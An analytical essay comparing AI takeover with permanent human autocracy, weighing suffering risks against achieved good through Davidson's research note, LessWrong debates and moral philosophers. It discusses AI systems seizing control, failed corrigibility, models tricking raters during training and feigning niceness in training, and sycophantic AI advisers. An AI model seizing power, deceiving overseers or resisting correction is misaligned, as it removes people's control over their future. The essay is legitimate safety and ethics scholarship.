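# Agreement on avoiding suffering and agreement on the good: comparing AI takeover with human autocracy

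## Two kinds of ruler and two ways to compare them

In an AI takeover, one or more AI systems seize lasting control of the world against human wishes. For example, the systems that run a country's power grid, factories and drones might permanently lock out their operators. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes AI systems gaining power from humans losing it, and asks what would have to be true for the first to cause the second. In a full takeover, both have happened, and people no longer decide anything important.

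Human autocracy here means lasting control of the world by one person or a small group with the help of obedient AI. Earlier dictators depended on generals, tax collectors and informers, any of whom might desert them. A ruler with good enough AI would depend on nobody. For example, a president whose army and police consisted of obedient machines could cancel elections without any soldier's cooperation. With good enough medicine, such a ruler might also live indefinitely.

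Whoever holds that kind of power could also decide what happens beyond Earth, which raises the possibility of an s-risk (short for "suffering risk"), a risk of suffering on a scale far beyond any that has existed on Earth. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* uses factory farming as a comparison. The number of land animals that people kill for meat each year rose from about 10 billion in 1970 to about 70 billion in 2020, and an s-risk would involve far more suffering than that. The guide sorts s-risks by cause. Some would be side effects, as when a civilisation forces astronomical numbers of digital minds to do its computing and does not care that they suffer (philosophers dispute whether digital minds could suffer at all). Others would be caused deliberately by a sadistic or vengeful ruler. Suffering could also occur without any agent causing it, for example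 among wild animals on distant planets.

Finally, reflection means revising one's values after considering more facts and arguments and having more time to think. For example, someone raised to believe slavery is natural might read the memoirs of people who escaped it and come to see it as an abomination. A ruler with superhuman advisers and centuries to reflect would have more opportunity to do this than anyone has ever had, but might not use it.

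### Avoiding the worst and achieving the good

We want two different things from whoever ends up in charge. The first is that they not bring about the worst outcomes. We measure this by how likely those outcomes are and how much suffering they contain. The second is that they make something good of the available resources. We measure this by the share of possible good, which is the positive value a future achieves as a fraction of the best that could be achieved.

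A ruler can do well at avoiding suffering and badly at achieving good, or the reverse. Suppose an AI fills every star system it can reach with machinery for factoring large numbers. Nobody lives there, so nobody suffers, but the AI achieves none of the possible good. Suppose instead that a human autocrat leaves 90 of every hundred star systems empty, fills nine with people leading splendid lives, and uses the last one as a prison where his enemies suffer without end. He achieves 9% of the possible good, but he also makes an s-risk come true. Anyone who thinks that nine systems of splendid lives cannot make up for one such prison has to prefer the AI's outcome.

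This distinction is easy to lose when reading about AI risk. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* sets out the standard argument that superhuman AI systems with goals of their own would probably want outcomes "about as bad as an empty universe by human lights". Roughly, the argument is that nobody has a workable way of giving an AI human goals, and most other goals give it a reason to control everything, which puts it in conflict with us. Value is also fragile, so even an agent with values similar to ours would generally create a future of virtually no value. Goals that are useful for a while and disastrous later are also easy to find. For example, an AI told only to maximise a company's revenue might do so until it had enough influence to pursue revenue in ways the company never wanted. This argument is about the share of possible good that is achieved. An empty universe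 contains no suffering, so it does as well as possible on the risk of the worst outcomes.

### Davidson's case that an AI might be the better ruler

Tom Davidson's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, which the research organisation Forethought published in January 2025 and revised in May, compares the two kinds of ruler. It is labelled as a rough research note, with a warning of low confidence in its methods and conclusions, but it is still the most direct treatment of the question.

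Davidson first compares the average person with the average AI system, before either has seized power. He points out that people fall far short of their own moral standards, whereas the AI systems of early 2025 struck him as humble, patient, honest and kind. He thinks the difference follows from how each came about. Evolution favoured ancestors who were selfish whenever they could get away with it. Growing up also rewards this to some extent, because parents, schools and courts try to punish bad behaviour but cannot read thoughts or watch all the time.

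AI developers come much closer to doing both. Their models first learn from text that contains plenty of human selfishness and malice. Then, in reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge a model's answers and the training process strengthens whatever they judged good. This stage doesn't reward selfishness, or at least not visible selfishness. Davidson concedes that as systems become superhuman, developers may increasingly reward them for tricking people into thinking the systems have done a better job than they have. He calls this a big question mark, and hopes that people can keep up by monitoring the systems' behaviour and even their thinking.

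Davidson also worries about extrapolating from the models of his day. Text from the internet is running out, and he expects much more training on automatically scored tasks, such as games, programming and AI research. Such training favours drives like making progress minute by minute, or never doing anything the task does not strictly require. If an AI with mainly those drives took over, it might spend the future on something with hardly any value from a human perspective. Davidson expects some training in being helpful, honest and harmless to survive, so he guesses that such an AI would waste large parts of the future but still create a good deal of value. A drive such as a passion for well-organised code would greatly reduce the good an AI creates, but it would not make the AI want to hurt anyone.

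### Why only agents that would seize power count

The relevant comparison is between the average human who would seize power and the average AI that would, rather than the comparison of all humans with all AIs used so far. Most people would never try to take over the world, and hopefully the same is true of most AI systems.

Davidson illustrates the difference with two curves on a scale from evil to saintly. The human curve is narrow because we know roughly what people like, such as happiness, games, love and friendship. The AI curve has a better average, but it is wide because we know much less about what future systems will value. A line marks how bad an agent's values must be before it seizes power, and the comparison includes only agents on the bad side of that line. The AI curve extends much further into the bad side because it is wider.

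An example with invented numbers shows how this can reverse the ranking. Suppose human values follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, AI values have an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 3, and agents seize power only if their values fall below −2. About 2% of the humans and 16% of the AI systems qualify, with average values of about −2.4 and −3.6 respectively. The AI systems are therefore more than a point worse than the humans after selection, although they were a point better before it.

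Davidson then retracts much of this distinction. He argues that whether an agent seizes power depends mostly on its drive to cooperate and to respect law, property and freedom, and only somewhat on what it wants the long-run future to look like. An agent that judges actions purely by their results has reason to take over even if the results it wants are good. An AI takeover would therefore mainly show that training for *corrigibility*, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off, had failed. That failure would be strong evidence that the AI is uncooperative but weaker evidence that its other values are bad, because corrigibility may be hard to instil for reasons that do not apply to kindness.

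How much this rescues the AI depends on how closely restraint and good values go together. Keep the invented numbers, and keep the fractions that seize power at 2% and 16%, but now let a lack of restraint decide who seizes power. If restraint has no correlation with good values, selection reveals nothing about values and the AI systems keep their one-point lead. If the correlation is perfect, they lose as before. The ranking flips at a correlation of about 0.45, assuming it is the same for both groups. I would not read anything into the exact figure, which comes from made-up inputs, but

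 the direction of the dependence is clear, and nobody seems to have measured the real correlation for AI systems.

Davidson also doubts that the AI curve is as wide as he drew it. He thinks the world divides naturally into high-level concepts that both people and machines learn, so an AI will probably care about things humans can recognise. He still concludes that conditioning on takeover should make us more worried about AI than we would be from the averages alone.

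It should make us more worried about humans too. People vary enormously in how moral they are, and the sort of person who would seize the world is likely to be self-obsessed and high in the dark triad of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. Davidson sees one mitigating factor, which is that such people often behave badly for personal gain, and a ruler with secure power and unlimited wealth has less to gain by it.

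Sadism and revenge are a separate case, because a sadist wants the suffering itself. Davidson associates both with humans and mentions s-risks alongside them. He argues that an AI with alien values would not want suffering for its own sake, and that developers will try not to train it to. He gives this argument only a few lines, although much depends on it. Cruelty in human rulers needs its own discussion. The Center on Long-Term Risk is less confident that AI would lack these motives, because training might favour a preference for harming others, much as evolution did, and a model might learn vengefulness from human text.

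Davidson adds that an AI capable of taking over would be very smart, and so less likely than a human to blunder in dealing with threats and commitments. He thinks this is "a very big deal", though he acknowledges that a human who followed AI advice could do equally well. Overall, he leans towards thinking that AI takeover is less bad than human autocracy.

### Objections on LessWrong

Davidson's *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* drew a long discussion on LessWrong, a forum where people argue about AI risk. One commenter said the arguments had left them thinking human takeover would be better in expectation, with significant uncertainty, and recalled that the topic was a common one at the Center on Long-Term Risk.

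One critic disputed the claim that AI systems will have recognisable goals, writing that neural networks trained by reinforcement learning routinely end up with goals quite different from the ones their trainers intended. A standard illustration is an image classifier that was supposed to identify tumours but learned to identify rulers instead. Another participant replied that this didn't quite address Davidson's claim, which was that AI goals will be expressible in human concepts, as "find the rulers" is. The critic accepted the point and said that the expectation of stranger goals in more complex systems was an intuition without strong evidence behind it. I think the reply is right but not very reassuring, because a goal that is easy to describe can still be worth nothing to us.

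In a related objection, the commenter evhub suggested that Davidson's view is correct in worlds where giving AI good values is easy and incorrect in worlds where it is hard. Evhub added that training that rewards outcomes, like the training OpenAI used for its o1 model, makes the hard worlds more likely. Davidson asked whether this changes how bad a takeover would be or only how probable it is, and evhub answered that it changes both. Another commenter argued that a sufficiently capable AI will behave nicely in training whatever its goals are, because training rewards nice behaviour, so the niceness Davidson observes is little evidence of what the AI would do with the world.

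One commenter countered that a selection effect favours the AI. If the question is whether to work on alignment (getting AI systems to have the values or obedience we intend), the relevant comparison is between worlds where alignment only just failed and worlds where it only just succeeded. An AI whose alignment only just failed is more likely to have kept some human values.

The critic who raised misdirected goals also objected that an AI takeover is much more likely to end in human extinction. Almost no competent human wants everyone dead, whereas many possible AI goals would lead to extinction, whether or not the AI cares about extinction as such. Another commenter replied that history is a poor guide because no human has ever had the power in question. Conquerors spared people partly because they needed them. Hitler needed his followers' cooperation, but if he could have replaced anyone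 on Earth with something he liked better, he might well have killed more than 95% of humanity. The critic answered that even then the survivors might one day recover, while extinction is final, and added that people want things from other people, even if only their fear. The other commenter replied that AI companions may come to satisfy those wants just as well.

Much of this dispute seems to me to be about which measure to use. The critic said that almost nothing is as bad as extinction, except the eternal torture that people who study s-risks worry about. Someone else in the thread wrote that extinction by AI can be preferable to rule by humans who are willing to inflict severe suffering. These two people could agree about every probability and still rank the rulers differently.

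A later comment argued that power-hungry people may have terrible wishes about what happens around them but rarely have strong preferences about other galaxies, so under a human dictator most of the universe might be pretty good and only the part near him bad. Another commenter pointed out that plenty of people have ugly views on how everyone ought to live, and that a ruler determined to survive would have no reason to leave distant resources to others. He might send machines to strip them for his own use.

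### Values after the takeover

Nearly all of these arguments concern the values a ruler has on the day of the takeover. Davidson considers later change only briefly. He notes that people a thousand years ago might have said that only God was good, and that those morals did not survive scientific and intellectual progress. The values of AIs might likewise drift beyond our recognition, but he answers that human values would also shift if humans stayed in control, so this should not count much against AI. He does not ask whether some parts of a ruler's values would shift more predictably than others.

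The Center on Long-Term Risk observes that most existing moral views agree on preventing severe suffering but disagree on what is positively valuable. It treats this as a reason to work on s-risks even for someone unsure which morality is right. The stronger *asymmetry claim* is that agents who start with different values would, after reflection, agree more strongly about what is very bad than about what is best.

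Davidson's case against the human ruler relies on sadism and revenge, which are desires for something very bad. His main worry about the AI is that it might waste the future by failing to bring about what is best. If the asymmetry claim is true, would reflection bring the two rulers closer together on the risk of the worst outcomes but no closer on the share of possible good they achieve?

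## Why agreement on evils might be stronger than agreement on goods

The belief that people can agree more easily about evils than about ideals is much older than the debate about AI. Several of its best-known defenders were philosophers who had seen Nazism firsthand. They were mostly thinking about what people in existing societies could agree on by talking to each other. Whether the belief also holds for a ruler with centuries to reflect and nobody to fear depends on why evils are easier to agree on.

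### The case in Popper, Shklar, Hampshire, Gert and Parfit

In *Utopia and Violence*, an address he gave in Brussels in June 1947, Karl Popper tried to explain why plans for an ideal society tend to end in bloodshed. He argued that science can show us how to reach an end but not which end to choose. People with different ideals therefore cannot always settle their differences by argument, and a planner committed to one blueprint has to win over his rivals or crush them. Carrying out the plan also takes a long time, and people change their minds before it is finished, so he has to keep suppressing second thoughts.

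Popper proposed working to remove concrete miseries instead. He thought people could agree fairly easily on which evils were the most intolerable, because poverty, disease and war are happening now, to people who can describe them. But we know ideal goods only from our own dreams or those of poets and prophets. On this account, evils are easier to agree on because we have better evidence about them.

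The political theorist Judith Shklar, who had escaped from the Gestapo, based her essay "The Liberalism of Fear" on a greatest evil rather than the greatest good from which political philosophers often start. That evil is cruelty and the fear it inspires. Kaufmann, in *Fear, liberalism of in Judith Shklar*, quotes her description of it as something "which all of us know and would avoid if only we could".

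Seven years earlier, in *Putting Cruelty First*, Shklar (1982) had been more guarded. She recalled a gentle Catholic friend who asked her, with some irritation, why liberals must bring everything down to cruelty. The friend thought cruelty a dreadful vice, but someone who believes that rejecting God is the worst wrong will rank pride above it. Shklar concluded that most of us might agree intuitively about right and wrong and still differ enormously in how we rank the vices. Putting cruelty first was a choice, and she thought few people had considered its consequences.

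Stuart Hampshire, an Oxford philosopher who interrogated leading Nazis, distinguished the minimum that every decent morality shares from the many ways of life people can build on it. McIntyre's *Intention, Intellect, and Imagination* quotes *Innocence and Experience* (1989), where Hampshire calls this shared part "a bare minimum, which is entirely negative". It consists of limits on murder, enslavement, imprisonment, torture, starvation, poverty and homelessness. Beyond that minimum, Hampshire expected permanent diversity. He thought nobody had given a sufficient reason for treating one end as supreme, and that inventing new conceptions of the good was the most distinctive thing human beings do. If he was right about that, a ruler who reflects for a thousand years may end up with more ideas of the good than he started with.

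In *How common morality relates to business and the professions*, Bernard Gert lists the evils he thinks everyone recognises: death, pain, disability, loss of freedom and loss of pleasure. He says all rational people would avoid these unless they had an adequate reason not to, and the first five of his ten moral rules forbid causing them. Gert acknowledges that many people think there is no substantial moral agreement, but he attributes this to philosophers' fondness for hard cases. They don't write about a man who hurts others simply because he dislikes them, because everyone readily condemns him.

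Gert's list gives less support to the asymmetry claim than it first seems to, because almost everyone also regards pleasure, freedom and ability as good. The real asymmetry in Gert's work is between prohibitions and precepts to help others. A person can obey "do not kill" towards everybody at all times, but nobody can relieve everybody's pain, so morality only encourages us to try. This explains why a shared morality would consist largely of prohibitions, but it doesn't show that people agree more about what is bad than about what is good.

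Derek Parfit's *On What Matters* (2011) contains the most ambitious version. Parfit held that what agony is like gives each of us a reason to want to avoid it, whatever we desire. He imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way except when they will fall on a Tuesday, and who would therefore choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this man irrational even though he makes no mistake about the facts. Parfit also distinguished between suffering being bad for the sufferer and its being bad impersonally, so that everyone has a reason to regret it. A sadist can accept that agony is bad for his victim and still deny that he has any reason to regret it.

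### Three reasons for an asymmetry

Three reasons to expect disagreement about evils to trouble us less than disagreement about goods are easy to confuse. One is that agents agree more about evils than about goods. This is the asymmetry claim itself, and most of the evidence for it is of the kind just described.

Another reason is that avoiding the worst outcomes takes much less agreement than reaching the best ones. Suppose one person's ideal future is a galaxy of silent monasteries and another's is a galaxy of carnivals. Each might think the other's future achieved only a hundredth of what was possible. But neither future contains a torture chamber, so both people avoid the worst outcomes without having agreed on anything.

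*Should we expect moral convergence?*, an unsigned set of early notes presented as speculative, says that extremely good arrangements of matter are an astronomically small fraction of all possible arrangements. The Center on Long-Term Risk similarly suggests that a utopia needs many conditions to hold at once, whereas a massive increase in suffering is a relatively simple condition and may be easier to prevent. If a utopia needs ten independent things to go right, and each has an 80% chance, the chance of all ten is about 11%.

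But avoiding the worst also requires meeting many conditions, because a ruler has to avoid every route to mass suffering. If there were ten routes, each with a 20% chance of being taken, the chance of avoiding them all would be the same 11%. So the number of conditions can't be what makes avoidance easier. It helps that extremely bad arrangements of matter are also rare, since most arrangements contain no minds. A ruler can therefore avoid the worst with almost any arrangement, but needs one of a very small fraction of them to achieve the best.

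People's ideals can also conflict more seriously than monasteries and carnivals do. The same notes give an example from population ethics. Total utilitarians add up the welfare in every life. Critical-level utilitarians count a life as an improvement only if its welfare exceeds some threshold, and count any life below the threshold as a loss. Suppose the most efficient way to produce welfare is to create vast numbers of minds that each exist for a moment and enjoy a little of it. Total utilitarians would consider a universe full of these minds ideal, while critical-level utilitarians would consider it a disaster on an astronomical scale. Nobody in it suffers, so it isn't an s-risk. But the example shows that agreement about "what is very bad" cannot extend much beyond suffering before it runs into disagreement about the good.

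How much a target's size matters depends on whether anybody is aiming at it. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards is extremely improbable, yet we readily believe in one once we see the cards on the table. The notes add that if God told us the future universe had been optimised for the best thing, we would be much less surprised than the odds suggest we should be. This is presumably because we know that people try to bring about good things.

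Another reason concerns motives. William MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that people sometimes produce good things for their own sake but seldom do the same with bad things. The worst possible world would need someone to optimise for it, and few people would. Popper would have agreed that people who do bad things for their own sake are rare, but he would have insisted that they exist, since he thought some people love violence and would find a life without it shallow.

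These reasons apply differently to the AI and the human autocrat. A ruler can miss a small target without having any values, so the first reason favours an AI that fills the sky with machinery for factoring numbers as much as it favours a kindly autocrat. MacAskill's point about motives favours any ruler who cares about good things, but two such rulers might still disagree about which things are good. Only the claim about agreement predicts that reflection would bring rulers with different values closer together. That claim could be false even if most rulers would avoid the worst outcomes.

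### Five questions about suffering

"Suffering is bad" is also a much thinner thing to agree on than it sounds. Someone who says it may still have any answer to most of the following questions:

1. Is suffering bad at all?
2. How much does it weigh against good things?
3. Whose suffering counts?
4. Can anyone deserve to suffer?
5. Is the agent moved to prevent it?

The philosophers above make a good case that reflective people would answer yes to the opening question. None of the other answers follows.

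**Weight.** The autocrat in the earlier example has nine star systems of splendid lives and one that is a prison. The suffering weight, *w*, is the number of units of good needed to offset one unit of suffering made with the same resources. If each star system counts as one unit of resources, his future is worth 9 − *w*, which is better than an empty universe if *w* is below 9 and worse if *w* is above 9. Two people who agree completely that the prison is terrible can therefore disagree about whether his empire should exist, if one puts *w* below 9 and the other puts it above.

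Philosophers are no closer to agreeing on *w* than anyone else. Popper thought we should never try to balance one person's misery against another's happiness, while classical utilitarians think we must. *The Usefulness of a Comprehensive Systematic Moral Theory* (Gert, 2011) observes that even people who believe pleasure is the only good and pain the only evil have no accepted way to decide how much pleasure makes up for a given pain, or to weigh the intense pain of a few against the milder pain of many.

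In *Population Ethical Intuitions*, Caviola, Althaus, Mogensen and colleagues (2022) report nine experiments, with 5,776 participants in total, on how ordinary people weigh suffering against happiness. Three tested what mixture of happy and unhappy people would make a population good on balance. Participants thought it needed more happy people than unhappy ones, so on average they gave suffering somewhat more weight than happiness. An average can hide large differences between individuals, and those differences matter most here because only one person's answer counts in an autocracy.

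In other experiments in the series, participants cared about a population's average welfare as well as its total, so they thought it better to add suffering people to a miserable world if the newcomers would raise the average. When the researchers prompted them to reflect, their preference for the population with the better total grew stronger. This is some evidence that reflection improves people's judgements about suffering. It also shows that people who think suffering is bad can approve of creating more of it, at least before they reflect.

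Surveys on torture show the same gap between condemning something and refusing to do it. In a survey of more than 21,000 people in 21 countries that Amnesty International published in 2014, 82% agreed that clear rules against torture are crucial because any use of it is immoral. But 36% also agreed that torture is sometimes necessary and acceptable to gain information that may protect the public, ranging from 12% in Greece to 74% in China and India. The two figures add up to 118%, so at least 18% must have agreed with both statements. Their answers can be consistent, because they may think torture is very bad but a bomb in a crowded station is worse.

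A strong conviction that suffering is bad can lead people to inflict it. Popper mentions people who burned heretics with the kind intention of saving souls from the eternal fire of hell. They knew burning was terrible, but thought eternal burning was so much worse that a short fire on Earth was worth it.

According to Gert, everyone agrees that morality protects moral agents, the beings whose actions can be judged morally. People disagree about whether it also protects animals and foetuses, and Gert thinks that informed, impartial and rational people cannot always resolve this disagreement. He was writing about existing controversies, but people would also disagree about whether morality protects digital minds. A ruler could obey every rule on Gert's list in his dealings with people and still run his economy on a trillion suffering programs.

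People tend to settle such disputes in their own interest. Shklar recounts Montesquieu's satire on the Spaniards in the Americas, who, once they had begun their cruelties, found it important to believe that their victims were not human, because otherwise people might suspect that the Spaniards were not Christian. A ruler whose industry depends on digital workers would have a similar motive for deciding that they feel nothing.

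**Desert.** The legal scholar John Humbach says that every child learns that hurting people is wrong, and that adults then learn a list of people who "deserve" it. Gert's procedure for judging whether someone may break a moral rule includes asking whether the person is punishing a wrong. Shklar reports that Montaigne thought any punishment beyond killing was cruel, and that the Church authorities objected. Parfit denied that anyone could deserve to suffer at all, but many people hold the opposite view, retributivism, and may still hold it after reflection.

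**Motivation.** An agent could answer all of these questions compassionately and still do nothing. *Externalists* about moral motivation think a person can sincerely judge that something is wrong without being at all moved to avoid it. According to the notes on convergence, if externalists are right, agents who discovered the moral truth would not automatically be moved to act on it. Hampshire came away from his interrogations doubting that education helps much and thinking that high culture and elementary decency have no significant correlation. Shklar's example is Uzbek, the tyrant in Montesquieu's *Persian Letters*, who is a model of enlightened rationality but torments the women in his harem while believing that they all love him.

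Gert's rules do not require people to prevent suffering they did not cause. Gert says that a person who never tries to relieve anyone's pain isn't morally good but need not be immoral. Shklar's definition of cruelty leaves out even more, because it covers only the wilful infliction of physical pain on a weaker being in order to cause anguish and fear. An AI that let its digital workers suffer because it didn't care would not be cruel in this sense, nor would an autocrat who spread wildlife across a thousand planets because he liked how it looked. So a ruler could sincerely share the revulsion that Shklar describes and still bring about either of these s-risks.

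### How many moral views make s-risks a priority

Disagreement about weight need not lead to disagreement about what to do, because many different weights lead to the same priorities when the amount of suffering at stake is large enough. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes several groups of views on which preventing s-risks comes at or near the top:

- Some people think suffering counts for more than other things, so that an act which increases it is acceptable only if it also brings about a much greater amount of good.
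- Others give extreme suffering absolute priority, so that no amount of good can make up for it.
- On a third family of views, it is bad to create a miserable life and at best neutral to create a happy one. This does not imply that suffering matters more than happiness among people who already exist.
- It is also common to think that extra happy lives add less and less to a large population, while an extra miserable life is just as bad however many there already are.
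- Finally, someone might decline to take a position on the value of whole populations and simply hold that we must not expose others to foreseeable risks of extremely bad outcomes.

Classical utilitarianism does not belong on the list. Suppose a plan has a 99% chance of producing a wonderful future and a 1% chance of producing an equally large amount of suffering. A classical utilitarian, who gives happiness and suffering equal weight, should take the plan because it is worth 0.99 − 0.01, or 98% of the wonderful future. If suffering counts 1,000 times as much, the plan is worth 0.99 − 10, or about −9 wonderful futures. The Center on Long-Term Risk accepts that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than human extinction, and that this limits how much these risks matter to anyone who expects the future to be very good.

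The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that moral uncertainty is a reason to prevent s-risks, because most moral views would approve. But the same uncertainty might instead be a reason to keep humanity alive so that our descendants can work out what matters. The Center replies that in many futures with s-risks, people with typical human values have already lost control, so nobody would be left to act on the answer. Civilisations might also settle distant stars before they finish reflecting, and then be too far apart to coordinate.

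Both arguments are advice for people who are uncertain and want to do what is right, so they wouldn't influence a ruler who is certain and doesn't want to do what is right. We also can't infer from the long list of views how likely any particular ruler is to hold one of them, since philosophers invent views without regard to how many people will adopt them.

### Vague evils and shared circumstances

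A sceptic might say that people agree about evils only while the evils stay vague. The political theorist Michael Walzer partly supports this objection in *On Negative Politics*. He accepts that tyrants resemble each other while the societies they threaten are very different. But he argues that people who resist a tyrant are always defending something, such as their families, their religion or their ordinary expectations of life, and that what counts as cruelty depends partly on what they value. When Shklar wrote about America, the country's history of slavery led her to focus on degradation more than bodily injury, and she ended up defending a right to work for a living wage.

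If that is right, the universal agreement about "cruelty" is partly agreement on a word. People disagree about whether unemployment, exile or an arranged marriage is cruel, and their answers vary with their ideals, as we would expect. Gert's own list includes loss of freedom, and he concedes that people cannot resolve their disagreement about how many road deaths to accept for more freedom to drive fast.

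Vague goods command agreement too, since nobody is against "flourishing". A fair test compares evils and goods described in the same amount of detail, and extreme suffering does rather well on that test. Suppose a man burns for a year without dying or fainting, for no purpose, having done nothing to deserve it. The more detail we add, the harder it becomes to find anyone who thinks his year is not bad. If we describe a year in one of the monasteries or carnivals in as much detail, somebody will think it dull, shallow, or a waste of a star's resources.

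This defence makes a narrower claim than Popper and Hampshire did. It covers agony, but probably not poverty and homelessness as such, which Hampshire included in his minimum. It also specifies that the suffering serves no purpose and that the sufferer has committed no crime, so it stipulates answers to the questions about weight and desert. These limits seem acceptable for comparing rulers on the worst outcomes, which involve more suffering than any dispute about speed limits.

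The worry that this agreement may depend on shared circumstances is harder to answer. Popper explained our agreement by saying that evils are "here and now" and that the people who suffer from them can tell us about it. Gert thought that rational people would accept rules against harm because they are fallible and vulnerable, and he said that morality is not a guide for gods or other omnipotent and omniscient beings. People have always needed protection from each other, but an autocrat with an obedient machine army and no natural lifespan does not, and an AI that has taken over the world may not either.

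Readers of the notes on convergence raised the same difficulty. One suggested extrapolating from history, if societies have already been moving towards the same morality. That would be good evidence only if they had done so independently and for shared reasons. Another suggestion was that moral truths are whatever practices people non-randomly converge on. Its proposer admitted that this depends partly on conditions that may not last, such as most agents having roughly equal physical and intellectual abilities. Permanent rule by one person or one AI system would end that equality.

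Our shared biology isn't much help by itself either. According to the notes, our final preferences would be very different if bees, lobsters or tigers had developed higher intelligence first. The writer uses this example against convergence in general, but it also bears on agreement about evils. A reflective tiger would presumably agree with us that being burned is bad for tigers, but it might be harder to persuade that being burned is bad for deer. Animals that evolved to avoid injury have much in common in how they regard their own pain, but what Parfit meant by the badness of suffering also includes the suffering of others.

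So any agreement that survives the loss of vulnerability would have to rest on what suffering is like rather than on anyone's need for protection. This is somewhat plausible, since a ruler who has been in agony will still remember what it was like after he becomes invincible. The notes describe a similar mechanism for goods, in which someone who experiences certain states may see that they are good, and a sufficiently adventurous civilisation might come to agree about them in this way. This counts against Popper's view that we know ideal goods only from dreams, because a ruler with superhuman advisers could experience many kinds of bliss himself.

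Such a ruler would learn that many things are good without learning which is best. The notes point out that there might always be an untried state a hundred times better than any he had sampled. To find the best, he would have to rank all the possibilities, including those nobody has experienced, whereas to avoid the worst he only has to recognise that each torment is bad enough to rule out, without knowing which is worst. This difference seems the best reason to expect the asymmetry to survive reflection, and it doesn't depend on the ruler being weak, mortal or afraid.

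The argument depends on the ruler caring about the suffering they recognise. A human autocrat can at least start from his own memories of pain and extend his concern to other people, as most people do to some degree. An AI might have no such memories, and might understand agony fully without caring whether anyone experiences it.

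## The ordinary autocrat with superintelligent advice

An average person remembers being in pain and cares to some degree about the pain of others. Suppose such a person came to rule the world permanently, without rivals and with an honest AI adviser far more capable than any human. Few real autocrats would be so average or so well advised. But past rulers were frightened, badly informed and short of money, so it is hard to tell how much of their cruelty came from their characters and how much from their situation. The imagined ruler has none of these problems and has the best possible conditions for reflection.

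### Herd's case that secure power improves people

Seth Herd (2026) argues in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* that most people would rule well in this position. (ASI, or artificial superintelligence, is AI that far exceeds human ability.) He starts by claiming that past rulers mostly hurt people for practical reasons. Leopold II of Belgium brutalised the Congolese because he wanted rubber. Russian nobles kept their serfs because freeing them would have impoverished the nobles, and some of the worst abuses seem to have happened when a noble was facing ruin. Sadism occurred but appears to have been rare. Herd admits that everything he knows about serfdom comes from asking AI models, so his account of it is an illustration rather than a historical finding.

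Ignorance did even more damage than greed. A party chief in the Soviet region of Ryazan promised Khrushchev he would triple meat production, and slaughtered so many animals that he crippled production for years. Herd thinks famines caused by bad management killed at least ten times as many people as malice did, although the ratio depends on how we classify deaths that a ruler foresaw and accepted.

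The next step in the argument is that secure power removes these motives. A ruler with an obedient superintelligence doesn't need anyone's labour, fear rebellion or rely on officials who lie to him. Many monarchs knew that losing the throne could mean torture and death for themselves and their families, but this ruler faces no such danger. He could make all his subjects richer than kings with a single instruction, so even slight goodwill would be enough for him to do it. Herd thinks almost everyone has some goodwill, since few people give nothing at all to strangers, even if most give little.

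Finally, Herd expects the ruler to improve over time. Critics will call him a tyrant and a buffoon, and he will probably ask his adviser whether they have a point. Today's AI systems often flatter their users, but Herd thinks a superintelligence would have to be good at telling truth from wishful thinking, so the ruler would get flattery only by asking for it. He would find it harder to forget that he had asked than to forget ordinary self-deception. Over centuries, his grudges and odd enthusiasms should fade. Some vanity might last, such as making his subjects celebrate his birthday for a thousand years, but most people would rather be remembered as heroes than as villains if both are equally easy.

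Herd summarises this as "secure power probably purifies", meaning that it makes a person's values more coherent. That is good if the person's motives are good on balance and very bad if they are not. He expects most people to end up with something like libertarian utilitarianism, in which they let everyone live freely and well but keep a large share of resources for their own projects.

He puts the probability of good to very good outcomes at 90–99%, including a substantial chance of near-optimal ones. He puts the probability of a truly horrible outcome at 1–10% for the people most likely to gain control of such an AI. He stresses that he is uncertain; these are guesses, and he found little earlier work on the question. By a "good" outcome he means one that its inhabitants, and many of the most thoughtful people today, would approve of. A future could easily meet that standard and still achieve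 only a tiny share of the possible good.

Herd's point about motives works better for avoiding suffering than for achieving good. A ruler who gains nothing from hurting people can leave them unhurt without having any particular ideal. But if digital minds do the work in his factories, and some of them suffer, his wealth may depend on them much as Leopold's depended on the Congolese. Herd lists the failure to recognise sentient AI among the mistakes a basically good ruler might make, and says that, unlike slavery or factory farming, it would bring no material advantage. That is true only if minds that do not suffer can do the same work as cheaply.

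### The reply by cousin_it

Herd developed his argument in a debate with a LessWrong user called cousin_it. They exchanged drafts privately for about a month, revising their statements to answer each other, and published them while still disagreeing. Much of the debate was about whether it would be safer to give powerful AI to many people instead. Both of them would rather nobody built an AI that simply obeys its owner.

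cousin_it argues from history that people generally suffer more when their rulers have more power over them. His example is Leopold, who treated Belgians well while treating the Congolese horribly. The same man ruled both, so a difference in character can't explain the difference in treatment. But Leopold also had more to gain from cruelty in the Congo, so the example fits Herd's explanation as well. To tell the two explanations apart, we would need a ruler with absolute power and nothing to gain from cruelty. cousin_it suggests the early United States, which did not need the labour of Native Americans, but Herd can answer that it wanted their land.

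The reply is stronger for a ruler who already has all the land he wants. Such a ruler could easily spare some resources for his favourite creatures, but cousin_it asks why those would be humans. He might prefer to design new creatures, or keep some people and discard the rest. This would be a catastrophe for the people he discarded, but it need not involve much suffering, because he could painlessly replace them with beings who led happy lives. This possibility therefore counts more against Herd's claim that the outcome would be good for humanity than against his claim that an s-risk is unlikely. A ruler might also remake people to fit an ideology, which raises the problem of fanatics.

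cousin_it also doubts that the adviser would be honest. Rulers have always preferred yes-men, and he thinks they will choose a yes-man AI, citing the US government's demand that Anthropic's AI not restrict it in any way. With constant flattery, the ruler might come to think of other people as less important or less real. Herd concedes part of this. He says that leaders collect sycophants, that people double down on bad decisions, and that they avoid anyone who raises painful questions, which might lead them to order the AI to flatter them. So the honest adviser is something we have assumed, and a real autocrat might not have one.

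A reader of Herd's post objected that he had shown only that powerful people are evil in the ordinary way. Most people are sometimes tempted to hurt someone for a small gain, and good people refuse. Herd replied that even the powerful usually have more empathy than sadism, and that profit would no longer matter to a ruler whose AI could produce whatever he wanted. If cruelty no longer brought any gain, Herd would be right to expect less of it. But even a ruler with unlimited wealth could still hurt people for convenience or entertainment, so one who would do so for a small gain would remain dangerous.

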